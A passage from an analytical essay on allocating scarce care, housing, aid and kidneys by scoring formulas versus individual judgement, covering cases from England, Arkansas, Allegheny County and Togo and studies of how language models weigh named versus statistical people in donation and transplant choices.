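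In England, NICE told doctors on 20 March 2020 to assess adults admitted to hospital with the Clinical Frailty Scale, which runs from 1 to 9, and to question whether intensive care was appropriate for people who scored 5 or more. The score depends partly on how much help someone needs with everyday tasks, so disability organisations objected that a healthy young person with a learning disability could score badly for reasons unrelated to surviving Covid. Within five days NICE told doctors not to use the scale for younger people or for people with learning disabilities, autism or other stable long-term disabilities. The objection succeeded without a named victim because anyone could see the mistake by reading the scale.

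### A multiplier that delayed kidney transplants

Part of the SOFA score depends on creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. Black Americans have higher average creatinine levels than white Americans, and ignoring this difference can make Black patients' kidneys look worse than they are. Kidney specialists had tried to solve the same problem by including race in their calculations, which harmed Black patients in a different way.

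Doctors use the level of creatinine in the blood to estimate how well the kidneys filter it. In the United States, a patient can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20 or when dialysis begins. A widely used formula from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for anyone recorded as Black. A Black patient whose age, sex and creatinine level would otherwise have given an estimate of 18 got 20.9, which was too high to start building up waiting time before dialysis.

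To qualify without dialysis, the Black patient's unadjusted estimate had to fall to about 17.3. At a decline of two points a year, reaching that level took nearly 17 months longer than reaching 20. The delay mattered because waiting time largely determines who gets a kidney.

The multiplier came from research in which Black participants' kidneys filtered more blood, on average, than those of other participants with the same creatinine level. It could improve the average estimate for a population and still be wrong for an individual patient, whose muscle mass, diet or ancestry might be far from average. This gives defenders of individual judgement a strong case, because a doctor who measured a patient's kidney function directly would have been correcting the score with better evidence. The doctor could have done the same for a patient nobody had heard of.

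The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network banned race-based estimates of kidney function for transplant candidates in 2022. From January 2023, it also required hospitals to search their records for Black patients who should have qualified earlier and to request credit for the missing waiting time. One of them, Jazmin Evans, learned that her waiting time should have started in 2015 instead of 2019, and she received a kidney in July 2023. The Associated Press reported that by March 2024 more than 14,300 people had received credit, averaging two years each. Reporters used Evans's case to illustrate the change, but hospitals did not need a sympathetic patient to prompt each correction.

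Other candidates moved down when these patients moved up. Their loss was real, though their earlier positions had depended partly on an error in the queue. The replacement formula is not exact either. Inker and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, found that a creatinine formula without the race term underestimated Black participants' kidney function by about four points on average and overestimated everyone else's by about four. Adding a blood test for the protein cystatin C made the estimates more accurate and reduced the difference between the groups. A hospital can order that test for anyone close to the threshold.

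## Algorithms that ration housing, home care and cash aid

People who lose out under a scoring formula make two complaints that are easy to confuse. Some say the formula used the wrong facts about them, as when a kidney formula overestimates how well a patient's kidneys work. Correcting such an error is compatible with *w* = 1, since it only improves the estimate of what the person needs. Others say they deserve more than people with the same facts, and that claim requires a *w* above 1.

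We can tell a request for a correction from a request for preferential treatment by asking whether the person complaining can accept that a stranger with the same facts should get the same result. Only someone who wants a correction can accept that.

### How Arkansas turned answers into hours

ARChoices, part of Medicaid in Arkansas, pays for carers who help elderly and disabled people live at home instead of in nursing homes. The state caps enrolment (at one point, at 8,176 people) and decides how many hours of care each person gets.

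*ARChoices*, Legal Aid of Arkansas' guide for recipients, describes how that decision changed. Until 2013 a nurse visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and set the hours. The state then introduced a questionnaire with more than 280 questions, but nurses still set the hours. In 2016 the state began setting them with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups. Nurses recorded each person's diagnoses, treatments and need for help with tasks such as eating or using the toilet, which they scored from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). The algorithm used some of these answers to place the person in one of 23 groups, and everyone in a group got the same number of hours. The state had chosen those numbers itself, and admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind them.

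In May 2016 a state review found that 47 per cent of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Officials said others had gained hours, but Legal Aid complained that the officials gave no figures for the size of the cuts or increases. Without those figures, nobody could tell whether the algorithm had moved care to people who needed it more or had mainly saved money.

### What the named claimants won

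Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, faced a cut from 56 hours of home care a week to 32. Ethel Jacobs, who was about 90 and had Alzheimer's disease, faced a cut from 46 to 35. Davis reported in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* that Ledgerwood won an internal appeal because the state had not adequately explained the reduction. Jacobs's case went to federal court. In November 2016, a week before she died, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for her in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016) on the lack of proper notice, but for the state on the claim that its decisions lacked ascertainable standards.

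The lawsuit also exposed errors in the software. The Markup (2020) reported that the company running it had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which reduced the care hours of hundreds of people. At trial, the method's creator and the state's software produced different results for the same client.

These were the clearest kind of correction, because they applied to everyone with the same condition. But people who filed ordinary appeals had little chance of finding such errors, because they couldn't show that the facts were wrong without knowing which facts the algorithm counted. Senior officials testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who brought the case, said that at one point only nine of the 196 people who had appealed had won, most of them on procedural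 grounds.

In January 2017 Ledgerwood and six other recipients sued in a state court. They alleged that the algorithm had reduced their care by an average of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). Judge Wendell Griffen temporarily stopped the state from cutting their hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order. The Arkansas Department of Human Services confirms that the order covered only the named plaintiffs. For 15 months, therefore, two people who gave identical answers could get different hours if only one had joined the lawsuit. As with Sarah Murnaghan's lung transplant, the court protected the people who sued, though here it only preserved their existing care until it could decide the case.

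In May 2018 Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone until it adopted the rule properly, because the original public notice had not explained the change. Neither this ruling nor the federal one decided how much care anyone needed.

The ban also harmed new enrollees. By the end of August, 1,869 of them were waiting for the state to award them any hours, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The head of a local agency for the elderly said that even 30 hours a week would help someone who had none. Giving everyone in the backlog that much would have meant about 56,000 hours of care a week. Griffen knew the plaintiffs by name, but many of the people waiting had probably not yet applied when he ruled, so they were statistical lives to him.

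The two sides disagreed about who was to blame for the backlog. Legal Aid argued that nurses could simply go back to setting the hours, but a federal official wrote in an email, quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, that the government would not approve a method based on professional discretion. Griffen lifted the ban in October 2018, after the state held public hearings and adopted a new rule. The state switched to a different method in January 2019, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. Under that method, 30 per cent of recipients were found ineligible for any care, and many lost it before they could appeal. After another lawsuit, the state agreed to pay almost $500,000 and fix the appeals process, as the lawyers recount in *Medicaid Home-Based Care*.

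Existing recipients could also argue that their families had relied on the programme. Ledgerwood's mother had given up a job to look after him, expecting the programme to pay her. A new applicant with the same disability might need the same care, but no relative would have given up a job in reliance on the programme. This argument for a slower cut doesn't require a *w* above 1, because reliance is an additional fact about the family, and an allocator could count it for everyone already in the programme.

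### Challenging a formula before anyone loses

Osman, Paul and Weil (2025), in *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare*, point out that when someone wins an appeal, the algorithm stays the same and the next person has to appeal again. They describe a more effective challenge in Missouri, which published a draft of a new formula for home care eligibility in 2018. Advocates and researchers audited the formula before it took effect and projected that more than half of existing recipients would lose their care. This projection let them challenge the formula without waiting for a sympathetic victim. The final version removed far fewer people.

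The three also wrote Upturn's *Calculated Need*, a study of home-care algorithms in five jurisdictions. They found that the same person could get significantly different results in different states, even though all the algorithms were supposed to apply the same federal requirement. An applicant who loses out this way may have no factual error to correct, but she can still argue that the formula weighs her facts wrongly. Correcting the formula would also help everyone like her.

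Osman and colleagues argue for a universal right to home care and say a fairer formula would not be enough. Their objection is to the size of the budget, so it doesn't depend on *w*, but somebody still has to divide the budget until it grows.

### Asking homeless people about their lives

American homelessness services that receive federal money must use an assessment tool to decide who gets priority for housing. The most common has been the VI-SPDAT, short for Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool. A caseworker asks about matters such as health, drug use, self-harm and risky sex, and the answers add up to a score. People who forget things or don't want to tell a stranger about their drug use can therefore lose priority.

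In a sample of 1,495 people, *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)* found that VI-SPDAT scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services. The result is hard to interpret because people with high scores are more likely to get housing, which may prevent their return. Petry, Hill and colleagues likewise warn in *Associations Between the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool and Returns to Homelessness* that administrative records cannot provide a formal test of the tool's validity.

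Later research in Utah found other weaknesses. NLIHC's *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools (SPDATs)* (2025), a summary by a US housing organisation, reports that the questions in the short version did not measure vulnerability consistently. The longer version was more consistent, perhaps because the people who administer it get more training. Rehn's *Chronically Inaccurate?* (2026) analysed 57,767 records from the state and found that people of colour, men, older adults and veterans received lower scores than others, although they often faced higher risks.

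These errors matter a great deal to people who don't get help. In Rehn's data, people who got no housing voucher returned to a shelter after a median of 28 days. The median was 841 days for people who got short-term help with rent (rapid rehousing) and 1,522 days for those in permanent supportive housing.

### Predicting harm in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, replaced the questionnaire in August 2020. In 2019, about 800 homes became available for more than 2,000 eligible households, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026). The county wanted to choose among these households more accurately, without asking people in a crisis to relive traumatic events.

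The new tool uses public records, such as jail stays, medical claims and earlier use of shelters. Statistical models use these records to predict several harms to a person over the next year if they remain without housing. The software turns each prediction into points, adds them up and produces a score from 1 to 10. Staff use the score to rank people on the waiting list.

For its first five years, the tool predicted only mental health hospital stays, frequent emergency room visits and jail bookings. The county added homelessness in 2025, and its methodology report, *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), shows why. The report measures accuracy by the *AUC*, the probability that a model gives a higher score to someone who later suffers a harm than to someone who doesn't. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5.

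| Harm predicted within a year | Weight in the updated score | AUC of the old score | AUC of the updated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homelessness | 1/2 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Mental health hospital stay | 1/6 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Four or more emergency room visits | 1/6 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Jail booking | 1/6 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The old score was therefore barely better than chance at identifying the people who would remain homeless, even though it was used to ration housing. An individual appeal probably wouldn't have revealed this.

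Housing reduces the harms that the county's models predict, so a model trained on everyone might underestimate the danger that people who received housing would have faced without it. When the county updated the models, the analysts therefore trained them only on people who had not received housing, and gave extra weight to those who most resembled the people who had.

The result is still a measure of risk, but an allocator that adds up statistical shares also needs to know how much housing would reduce that risk. The county says that supportive housing effectively eliminates future homelessness. If so, a person's risk of homelessness also measures how much they would benefit from housing. Rehn estimates a smaller effect, a 65 to 72 per cent cut in the risk of returning to a shelter, but the ranking would not change if the percentage were the same for everyone. This is harder to assume for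 jail bookings or emergency room visits, which make up a third of the score.

Adding homelessness also changed who came first. Men in the training data had a 38 per cent chance of being homeless within a year, compared with 26 per cent for women. Among single people with the top score, the proportion of women fell from 30 to 23 per cent. A woman who loses her place this way could argue that the score should include dangers it doesn't predict, such as domestic violence, but not that her records are wrong. The county handles domestic violence separately, by reserving some beds for victims.

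### How often caseworkers depart from the score

If an applicant has hardly any public records, staff can use a short questionnaire to produce a second score, and they then use the higher score. The questionnaire is required if, for example, the applicant has recently moved to the county or is fleeing domestic violence, and staff sometimes use it in other cases. They can also hold a case conference if a score doesn't fit what the applicant has told them.

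*Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,219 assessments of single adults after the tool's launch. One author had led the tool's development. Staff used the second questionnaire in 399 cases (18 per cent), although the county had estimated that records would be too thin in about 5 per cent. These figures are an imperfect measure of discretion, because staff mostly gave reasons such as thin records or a client who had not always lived in the county.

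The second questionnaire helped white applicants more often, determining the final score for 20.7 per cent of them and 8.0 per cent of Black applicants. Among people who took it, 30.0 per cent of white applicants and 15.4 per cent of Black applicants later enrolled with a housing provider. This difference was no longer statistically significant once Cheng and colleagues controlled for eligibility and other factors, but the sample was small. Among people ranked only by the automated score, white and Black applicants enrolled at similar rates.

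This doesn't show that staff favoured white applicants they had met. The county had better records on Black applicants, so fewer of them needed a second assessment. But because the higher score counts, anyone who gets two has an advantage. Cheng and colleagues found no correlation between the two scores. If each score from 1 to 10 were equally common and a person's two scores were unrelated, the chance of a top score would be 10 per cent with one assessment and 19 per cent with two. The county can reasonably reply that a low first score may only reflect missing records, but raising one person's priority still lowers somebody else's.

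Staff also affect the outcome without changing any scores. They take an applicant off the list if they can't reach that person for 45 days, unless the person is in a shelter or an outreach programme.

### Does meeting the applicant add information?

Meeting the applicant sometimes adds information. De Liban described an Arkansas assessment that listed no foot problems because the person was an amputee, an error anyone in the room could have corrected. A caseworker may also learn that an applicant's "stable address" is a violent partner's flat.

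In Utah, assessments of the same person were more consistent when the same assessor did them than when different assessors did. The researchers suggest that familiarity makes people more open and helps assessors notice changes. That is plausible, but consistent scores can still be inaccurate. An assessor who felt equally sorry for someone at both meetings, or who remembered the earlier answers, would also give consistent scores.

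A better test would follow people whom staff moved up the list but who did not get housing. If staff had noticed a risk that the score missed, these people should suffer more harm than others with the same original score. If both groups fare equally badly, the higher priority reflected sympathy or chance. A similar comparison suggested that exception points gave some American liver patients too much priority. Researchers could test a language model's reading of case notes in the same way.

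The Allegheny figures give an idea of how much more homelessness could result if caseworkers acted on sympathy alone. Among unhoused people with a top score, 58 per cent used a shelter or had contact with outreach workers in the following year, compared with 32 per cent of all applicants. If housing removed this risk completely, a caseworker who housed an average applicant she had met, rather than an unknown one with a top score, would prevent 0.32 expected cases of homelessness instead of 0.58. Unless she had learned something relevant that was not reflected in the score, her choice would imply a *w* of at least 1.8.

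### Phone records and emergency cash in Togo

In Togo, the government had to distribute emergency aid during the pandemic without meeting the applicants. It first paid people in and around the capital through a programme called Novissi, then expanded the programme to the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons (small administrative districts). As *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) explains, applicants registered with a SIM card, and a model used their past calls and other phone use to predict how much they consumed each day. Those who qualified received five monthly payments by phone. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) reports that the government and the charity GiveDirectly paid hundreds of thousands of people between November 2020 and August 2021.

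The realistic alternative was to pay everyone in the poorest areas. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of such methods, reports an AUC of 0.70 for the phone model, compared with 0.64 for choosing by prefecture and 0.59 for choosing by canton, a smaller district. The phone model also reduced exclusion errors, in which poor people miss out on aid, by 4 to 21 per cent, a useful improvement that still leaves many poor people without help. If choosing by area would have missed 50 of every 100 eligible people, the model would have missed between about 40 and 48.

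Accuracy also varied between regions, and individual predictions can be wrong for simple reasons. If several people share a phone, its records may make one of them look richer than she is. An applicant who points this out is asking for a correction.

People without phones could not receive the payments, which arrived as mobile money, according to *Machine Intelligence in Africa* (2024). In Afghanistan, *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) found that phone records identified the very poorest households nearly as accurately as surveys of possessions or spending did, but only among households that owned phones.

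A person who never registers has no score to appeal, and officials may be sure such people exist without being able to name one. Suppose a government can afford either to pay 100 registered applicants who have complained about their scores, or to send staff to villages where they expect to find 120 equally poor people without phones. The money goes to the villages if the government gives identified and statistical people equal weight (*w* = 1), but to the applicants if it gives identified people more than 1.2 times as much weight (*w* > 1.2).

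## How language models treat named people and large numbers

The scores in Allegheny County and Togo come from fixed lists of data, such as jail stays or phone calls. A large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text, could also read a caseworker's notes or an applicant's letter. The model could use facts that nobody thought to list, but it might also respond to a moving story the way some human donors do.

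*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) tested whether language models give more to identified victims. Its ten experiments covered 16 models from nine developers and produced 51,955 usable answers. In the usual set-up, a model read that it had earned $5 for completing a survey and could give any whole number of dollars to Save the Children. It then read about either a named child, such as Rokia, or millions of hungry people in four African countries. The money was imaginary and a model has nothing else to spend it on, so the amount given shows which answer the model tends to produce, not what it would sacrifice.

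### A small average and a wide spread

In the first experiment, the average gift was $4.06 to a named child and $3.79 to the famine victims. The difference is a Cohen's *d* of 0.22, about twice the estimate for people before correcting for publication bias.

That average describes few of the models. Nine gave more to the named child, five gave less, and two gave the full $5 every time.

| Model | Gift to named child | Gift to famine victims | Difference | Cohen's *d* |
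|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | $1.18 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | $0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | $0.40 | 0.40 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | $5.00 | $4.90 | $0.10 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −$0.05 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −$0.30 | −0.43 |
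| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −$0.68 | −0.85 |

Cohen's *d* is a poor guide here because many models give nearly the same answer every time, which makes even a tiny difference look large. Claude Opus 4.6 has a *d* of −0.30 for a difference of only five cents. Grok 4's difference is four times Granite's, but their effect sizes are close.

The results at both ends of the table are also fragile. Kimi's figure is based on only 35 answers. GPT-5.2's result depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. It gave the named child 40 cents more than the famine victims at a temperature of zero, but a dollar less at 0.7. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B moved the other way, from slightly favouring the famine victims to giving the named child $2.20 more. A company could therefore reverse which victims its allocator favours by changing a setting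 that most users never see.

Even the pooled figure of 0.22 is uncertain. An appendix reports an effect of 0.24 at a temperature of zero and 0.10 at 0.7. About three-quarters of the trials used the higher temperature, so weighting the two effects by number of trials would give roughly 0.13.

### Does training for helpfulness increase the effect?

A *base* model has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Raiyan argues that this later training amplifies the preference for identified victims, because raters reward warm, sympathetic answers. The main evidence comes from the pair of Llama 70B models, whose effect size was 0.47 before the later training and 1.38 after it.

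The effect size was nearly three times as large in the instruction-tuned model as in the base model, mostly because the instruction-tuned model's answers varied much less. In dollars, the preference hardly changed. The base model gave the named child 86 cents more, and the instruction-tuned model gave 99 cents more. The instruction-tuned model also gave the named child the $5 maximum every time, which removed all variation from those answers and may have hidden a larger preference.

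The pair is also not a clean experiment, as Raiyan acknowledges, because the two models differ in several stages of training. The smaller Llama pair doesn't help, because its trained version always gave $5 and its base version often failed to answer in the required format.

Raiyan also suggests that models built for reasoning reverse the effect. DeepSeek R1 fits this account, since it favoured the famine victims while the less reasoning-focused DeepSeek V3 favoured the named child by 71 cents. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also reasons by default, had one of the largest preferences for the named child.

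### Thinking before giving

In another experiment, Raiyan told models what to think about before they answered. One instruction was to think step by step about the situation, the gift's impact, how many people it could help and the best use of charitable money. A second was to focus on the victims' feelings and daily lives, and a third was to focus on lives saved per dollar, cost-effectiveness and total welfare.

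| Instruction | Gift to named child | Gift to famine victims | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Think about feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Think about cost-effectiveness | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Step-by-step thinking widened the gap, even though the instruction mentioned numbers and effectiveness. Thinking about cost-effectiveness closed it, mainly by raising the gift to the famine victims by 40 cents. The people who did arithmetic mainly gave less to Rokia instead.

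Raiyan attributes the step-by-step result to sympathy that builds up as a model writes one sympathetic sentence and then another that fits it. This is plausible, but Raiyan did not analyse what the models wrote. Another possible explanation is the wording of the stories. The text about Rokia says that the gift will change her life and lists the food, schooling and medical care it will help to provide. The famine text describes the need without saying what a gift would achieve. A model reasoning about the impact of its gift therefore has more information in Rokia's case.

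The models also may not have reasoned before choosing an amount. The required format began with the size of the gift and ended with a brief explanation, so a model that followed it strictly and had no hidden reasoning stage would have named an amount before writing any reasoning.

Raiyan asked models to rate their distress and empathy. These ratings statistically accounted for about a third of the effect of identification, with distress accounting for most of that share. But this experiment has the same problem, because the required format put the ratings after the gift. A model that has just written "$5" may simply produce ratings to match.

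In another experiment, models answered either arithmetic problems or questions about their feelings before the appeal. They gave the named child $2.84 after arithmetic and $3.35 after the feelings questions, while gifts to the famine victims barely differed. Since no group skipped both tasks, the result doesn't show whether arithmetic reduced the preference for the named child or the feelings questions increased it.

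### Knowing about the bias

Most models can describe the identifiable victim effect, and they identified it correctly 94.5 per cent of the time when Raiyan asked about it directly. Yet a short lesson about the effect, like the one Small and colleagues gave to people, made the models favour the named child more. Gifts to the child stayed the same and gifts to the famine victims fell by 18 cents, so the gap grew from 36 to 54 cents.

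This is nearly the opposite of the human result, in which the lesson made people give less to Rokia, though Raiyan describes it as a close replication.

A summary table in the same paper lists the lesson as reducing the effect from 0.35 to 0.19, which contradicts the text. These numbers resemble the 36-cent gap before the lesson and the effect size of the fall in gifts to famine victims, both reported elsewhere in the paper. The table probably combines different measures by mistake, and the detailed results are more credible.

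Telling models what to do worked little better. In one version, the prompt called the preference irrational and told the model to be consistent and put resources where they would do the most good. The effect size was still 0.27, compared with 0.35 and 0.30 when the prompt only described how people behave. Designers therefore have little reason to assume that an allocator instructed to "treat everyone equally" will do so.

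### When Rokia and the famine share a budget

Because models can respond to separate appeals without choosing between them, Raiyan also offered models a single $5 budget to divide between Rokia and a general fund for millions of people, with the option of keeping some. On average, the models gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28 and kept the rest, so Rokia received about two-thirds of what they gave away. By contrast, when Erlandsson let people divide money between identified and unidentified patients, most split it equally.

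Raiyan nevertheless lists side-by-side comparison as one way to reduce the preference, because the average gift in the combined condition fell between the average gifts to Rokia alone and to the famine victims alone. How the gift was split between them is more relevant to an allocator, and the split strongly favored Rokia.

These results don't show that the models have an identified-person weight of about 2. An allocator with *w* = 1 would give the whole budget to whichever option saved more lives per dollar, and the prompt didn't include that information. If a dollar given to Rokia's project did more good than a dollar given to the fund, favouring her would be right even at *w* = 1. None of the ten experiments included a choice between saving one named person and saving a stated number of others with the same money, a choice that would reveal *w*.

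### More victims, smaller gifts

The models also gave less as the number of hungry children rose. The average gift was $3.29 for one child and $2.38 for three million, a fall of about 28 per cent. The number of children explained only 6 per cent of the variation in gifts, and it had no effect on some models' gifts.

Part of the fall may again come from naming, because the single child in this experiment had a name and the larger groups did not. Raiyan also assumes that a rational donor would give more when there are more victims, but $5 buys the same amount of food whether a thousand children are hungry or a million. An allocator should look at how many people the money would help, and the experiment didn't vary that. Still, a larger number of victims doesn't justify giving less.

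Identifying the children raised the models' gifts to a group at least as much as their gifts to a single child, whereas the people in Kogut and Ritov's experiment responded mainly to a single identified child. Adding names and life stories raised the models' average gift to one sick child from $3.33 to $3.60 and their average gift to a group of eight from $3.13 to $3.59, so the group with full stories received no more than the single child.

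### The story matters more than the name

Raiyan used six increasingly detailed descriptions of one child to try to find out how much information it takes to trigger the preference. Adding the child's age raised the average gift by 38 cents. Adding her sex, name and home then lowered it to $3.27. Only a full story, with details of her looks, family and illness, brought it back up to $3.62.

A name alone did not help the child. The models seem to have responded to the child's story, which weakens the claim that they favour identified people as such, since even the least detailed description was of one particular child in need.

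The size of the effect also varied greatly with the choice of stories. In an experiment that compared victims in the United States, Moldova and Mali, effect sizes ranged from 0.99 to 1.26, about five times the result of the first experiment. The named children there were in hospital, dangerously underweight and likely to die without money for treatment. The statistical descriptions gave the number of children in a region who lacked health care or faced serious illness, so someone who cared only about urgency would also have favoured the named children.

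The models gave an average of $4.08 to named children near the supposed donor, such as an American girl called Emily, and $3.80 to named children in Mali. Much of this difference came from one model, GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 to the nearby children and $2.76 to the distant ones. Gifts to the statistical victims varied by only eight cents, so the models discriminated more when the children were identified.

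For the city with 400 applicants and 50 flats, the notes would be a greater danger than names, which every applicant has. One caseworker might write two pages about an applicant's children and another two lines about someone in equal need. If the model ranking them responded to stories as these models did, the first applicant could move up the list without having told the city anything relevant to the decision. Raiyan's experiments make that a reasonable worry, but they concern small charitable gifts, and a model might respond differently to a housing file. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so the figures for individual models are already out of date.

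### Choosing between two kidney patients

In the kidney allocation experiments, the prompt describes two individual patients in equal detail. Neither is a statistical person, so the experiments can't measure *w*, but they can show how models weigh one patient's claims against the other's and what models do when the claims are nearly equal.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models choices that earlier researchers had given to people. In the first experiment, each model considered 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking or number of dependents, and repeated the set 60 times.

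The models mostly agreed with the majority of people about age and drinking, favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but disagreed with them about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favour patients with fewer dependents, while most people favoured patients with more.

The models' answers also varied far less than people's. On average, 17.3 per cent of people went against the majority choice for a pair. Most of the models went against their own usual choice in between 0.2 and 6.2 per cent of answers. Llama 3.3 70B did so in two answers out of 840.

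Dickerson and colleagues see this uniformity as a failure to represent reasonable disagreement. The concern is fair when a model advises a hospital, since a confident answer can hide that many people would choose differently. It is less convincing when the model itself allocates the resource. People's answers vary because they hold different views, and few would want two identical patients to get different results depending on who was on duty. But a uniform model can turn a narrow majority into an absolute rule. If 60 per cent of people would favour the younger of two patients, a model that always followed the majority would never give the older one the kidney.

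### One trait above all others

The researchers next looked at how models rank whole profiles. They combined two ages (30 and 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month and five a day) and two states of health (no other major problems and skin cancer in remission). This made eight profiles and 28 pairs, which 289 people had already judged.

People usually put age before drinking but made exceptions, for example when the younger patient drank heavily and had also had cancer. By contrast, both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. An allocator that followed either rule would ignore any difference in health, however large, unless the patients were tied on age or drinking, whichever it put first.

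These priorities depended on how the cases were presented. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking first when they could see their earlier answers, but put age first when each pair came in a fresh conversation. In fresh conversations, when one patient was younger and the other drank less, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked whichever patient the prompt listed first. A hospital that used these models could give a kidney to the wrong patient because of the order of the files or the cases the model had handled earlier.

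Another reported instability may be a clerical error. On two of the original 14 pairs, several models seemed to reverse their choices at the lowest and highest temperatures but not at the middle one. An accidental swap of the results for those two pairs would explain the reversals.

The models agreed with people most when one patient was better on every trait. They often departed from the majority in cases that the original researchers had chosen because people disagreed about them. In those cases, models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, while people gave more weight to waiting time and obesity. Disagreeing with people is not always a fault, since an allocator that adds up expected benefits should count years of life gained. Giving weight to working hours is much harder to defend.

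News reports in September 2026 presented the research as a comparison between AI and doctors. Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (2026) did so without naming the study in its headline or summary. Montor (2026), in *Greffe de rein, l’IA ne tranche pas comme les médecins*, attributed the finding to a team from Penn State University and elsewhere that had presented it at the FAccT conference, which matches the work of Dickerson and colleagues. But the researchers did not recruit their human participants as doctors. Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, the university's announcement, describes them as people with no specified medical training. The results therefore show how models differ from members of the public, and transplant specialists might differ from both.

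### Tossing a coin

Dickerson and colleagues also tested whether models would leave the choice to chance, as Stefánsson recommends when two kidney patients have equal claims. They repeated the 14 choices with a third option, to flip a coin. People chose the coin flip fairly often, across most of the pairs. The models almost never did, though Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the others. Rewording the option as "both patients are too similar", or as a request for more information, made little difference overall.

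Two months after the conference, largely the same team reported an apparently opposite result in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026). They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 versions. Patient A had no unhealthy habits. Patient B had drunk heavily, smoked or abused drugs, but had stopped after the diagnosis, was unlikely to relapse and had the same prospects as Patient A. The model could choose either patient or decide randomly.

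The models decided randomly in 82.6 per cent of trials. In an earlier study, 67.6 per cent of people who answered the same question chose Patient A, 3.2 per cent chose Patient B and the rest left it to chance.

In a related set of cases, models and people rated Patient B about equally responsible for the habit, with averages of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But when asked whether it would be unfair to decide on the basis of the habit, models averaged 5.6 on a seven-point scale of agreement and people averaged 3.9.

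Hosseini and colleagues also examined 450 written explanations from five models. Where a model had rated the patient highly responsible but still chose randomly, 97 per cent of the explanations acknowledged the responsibility and then set it aside for reasons of fairness. The explanations were classified by keyword search, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution. A model's explanation can also misdescribe what produced its answer, but these explanations were consistent with the choices.

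The models' choices also depended on what the patients had known. The models chose Patient A in 24.2 per cent of trials when both patients had known that the habit could damage their kidneys, and in 7.5 per cent when neither could easily have found out. People's views hardly changed. The models were just as lenient when a person or an AI had wrongly told Patient B that the habit was safe.

The exceptions included Llama 4 Scout, which chose Patient A almost every time and never decided randomly, and GPT-5.4-mini, which chose Patient B in about a fifth of trials. Turning on extended reasoning raised the overall rate of random choice from 81.5 to 88.0 per cent, mostly because of changes in two models.

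### Why one study found coin tosses and the other did not

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the conflict to how the patients differed. In the earlier experiments, one patient might be younger or healthier, or have children to support, and the models treated these as good reasons to choose one patient over another. In the later ones, the only difference was blame for a past habit, which most models would not use as a reason.

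This is probably much of the answer, but it doesn't cover every case. In three of the earlier study's 14 pairs, the patients differed only in how much they had drunk before the diagnosis. When the models had to pick a patient, they nearly always picked the lighter drinker, and most still did not toss a coin when given the option.

The descriptions of those patients did not say that the heavier drinker would do as well after a transplant, so a model could have treated drinking as a sign of a worse outcome instead of a moral failing. The prompt in the later study ruled that out. Results from Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning also support this reading. It decided randomly in every kidney and lung cancer trial, but when the scarce treatment was a hip replacement, where smoking makes infection and slow healing more likely, it chose the non-smoker in 85 per cent of trials.

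The wording of the random option made little difference to how often models chose it. Hosseini and colleagues retested five models, which chose the option in 79.3 per cent of trials when it was worded "decide randomly" and 73.5 per cent when it was worded "flip a coin". When the option was instead to decline to choose, the models took it in 59.1 per cent of trials.

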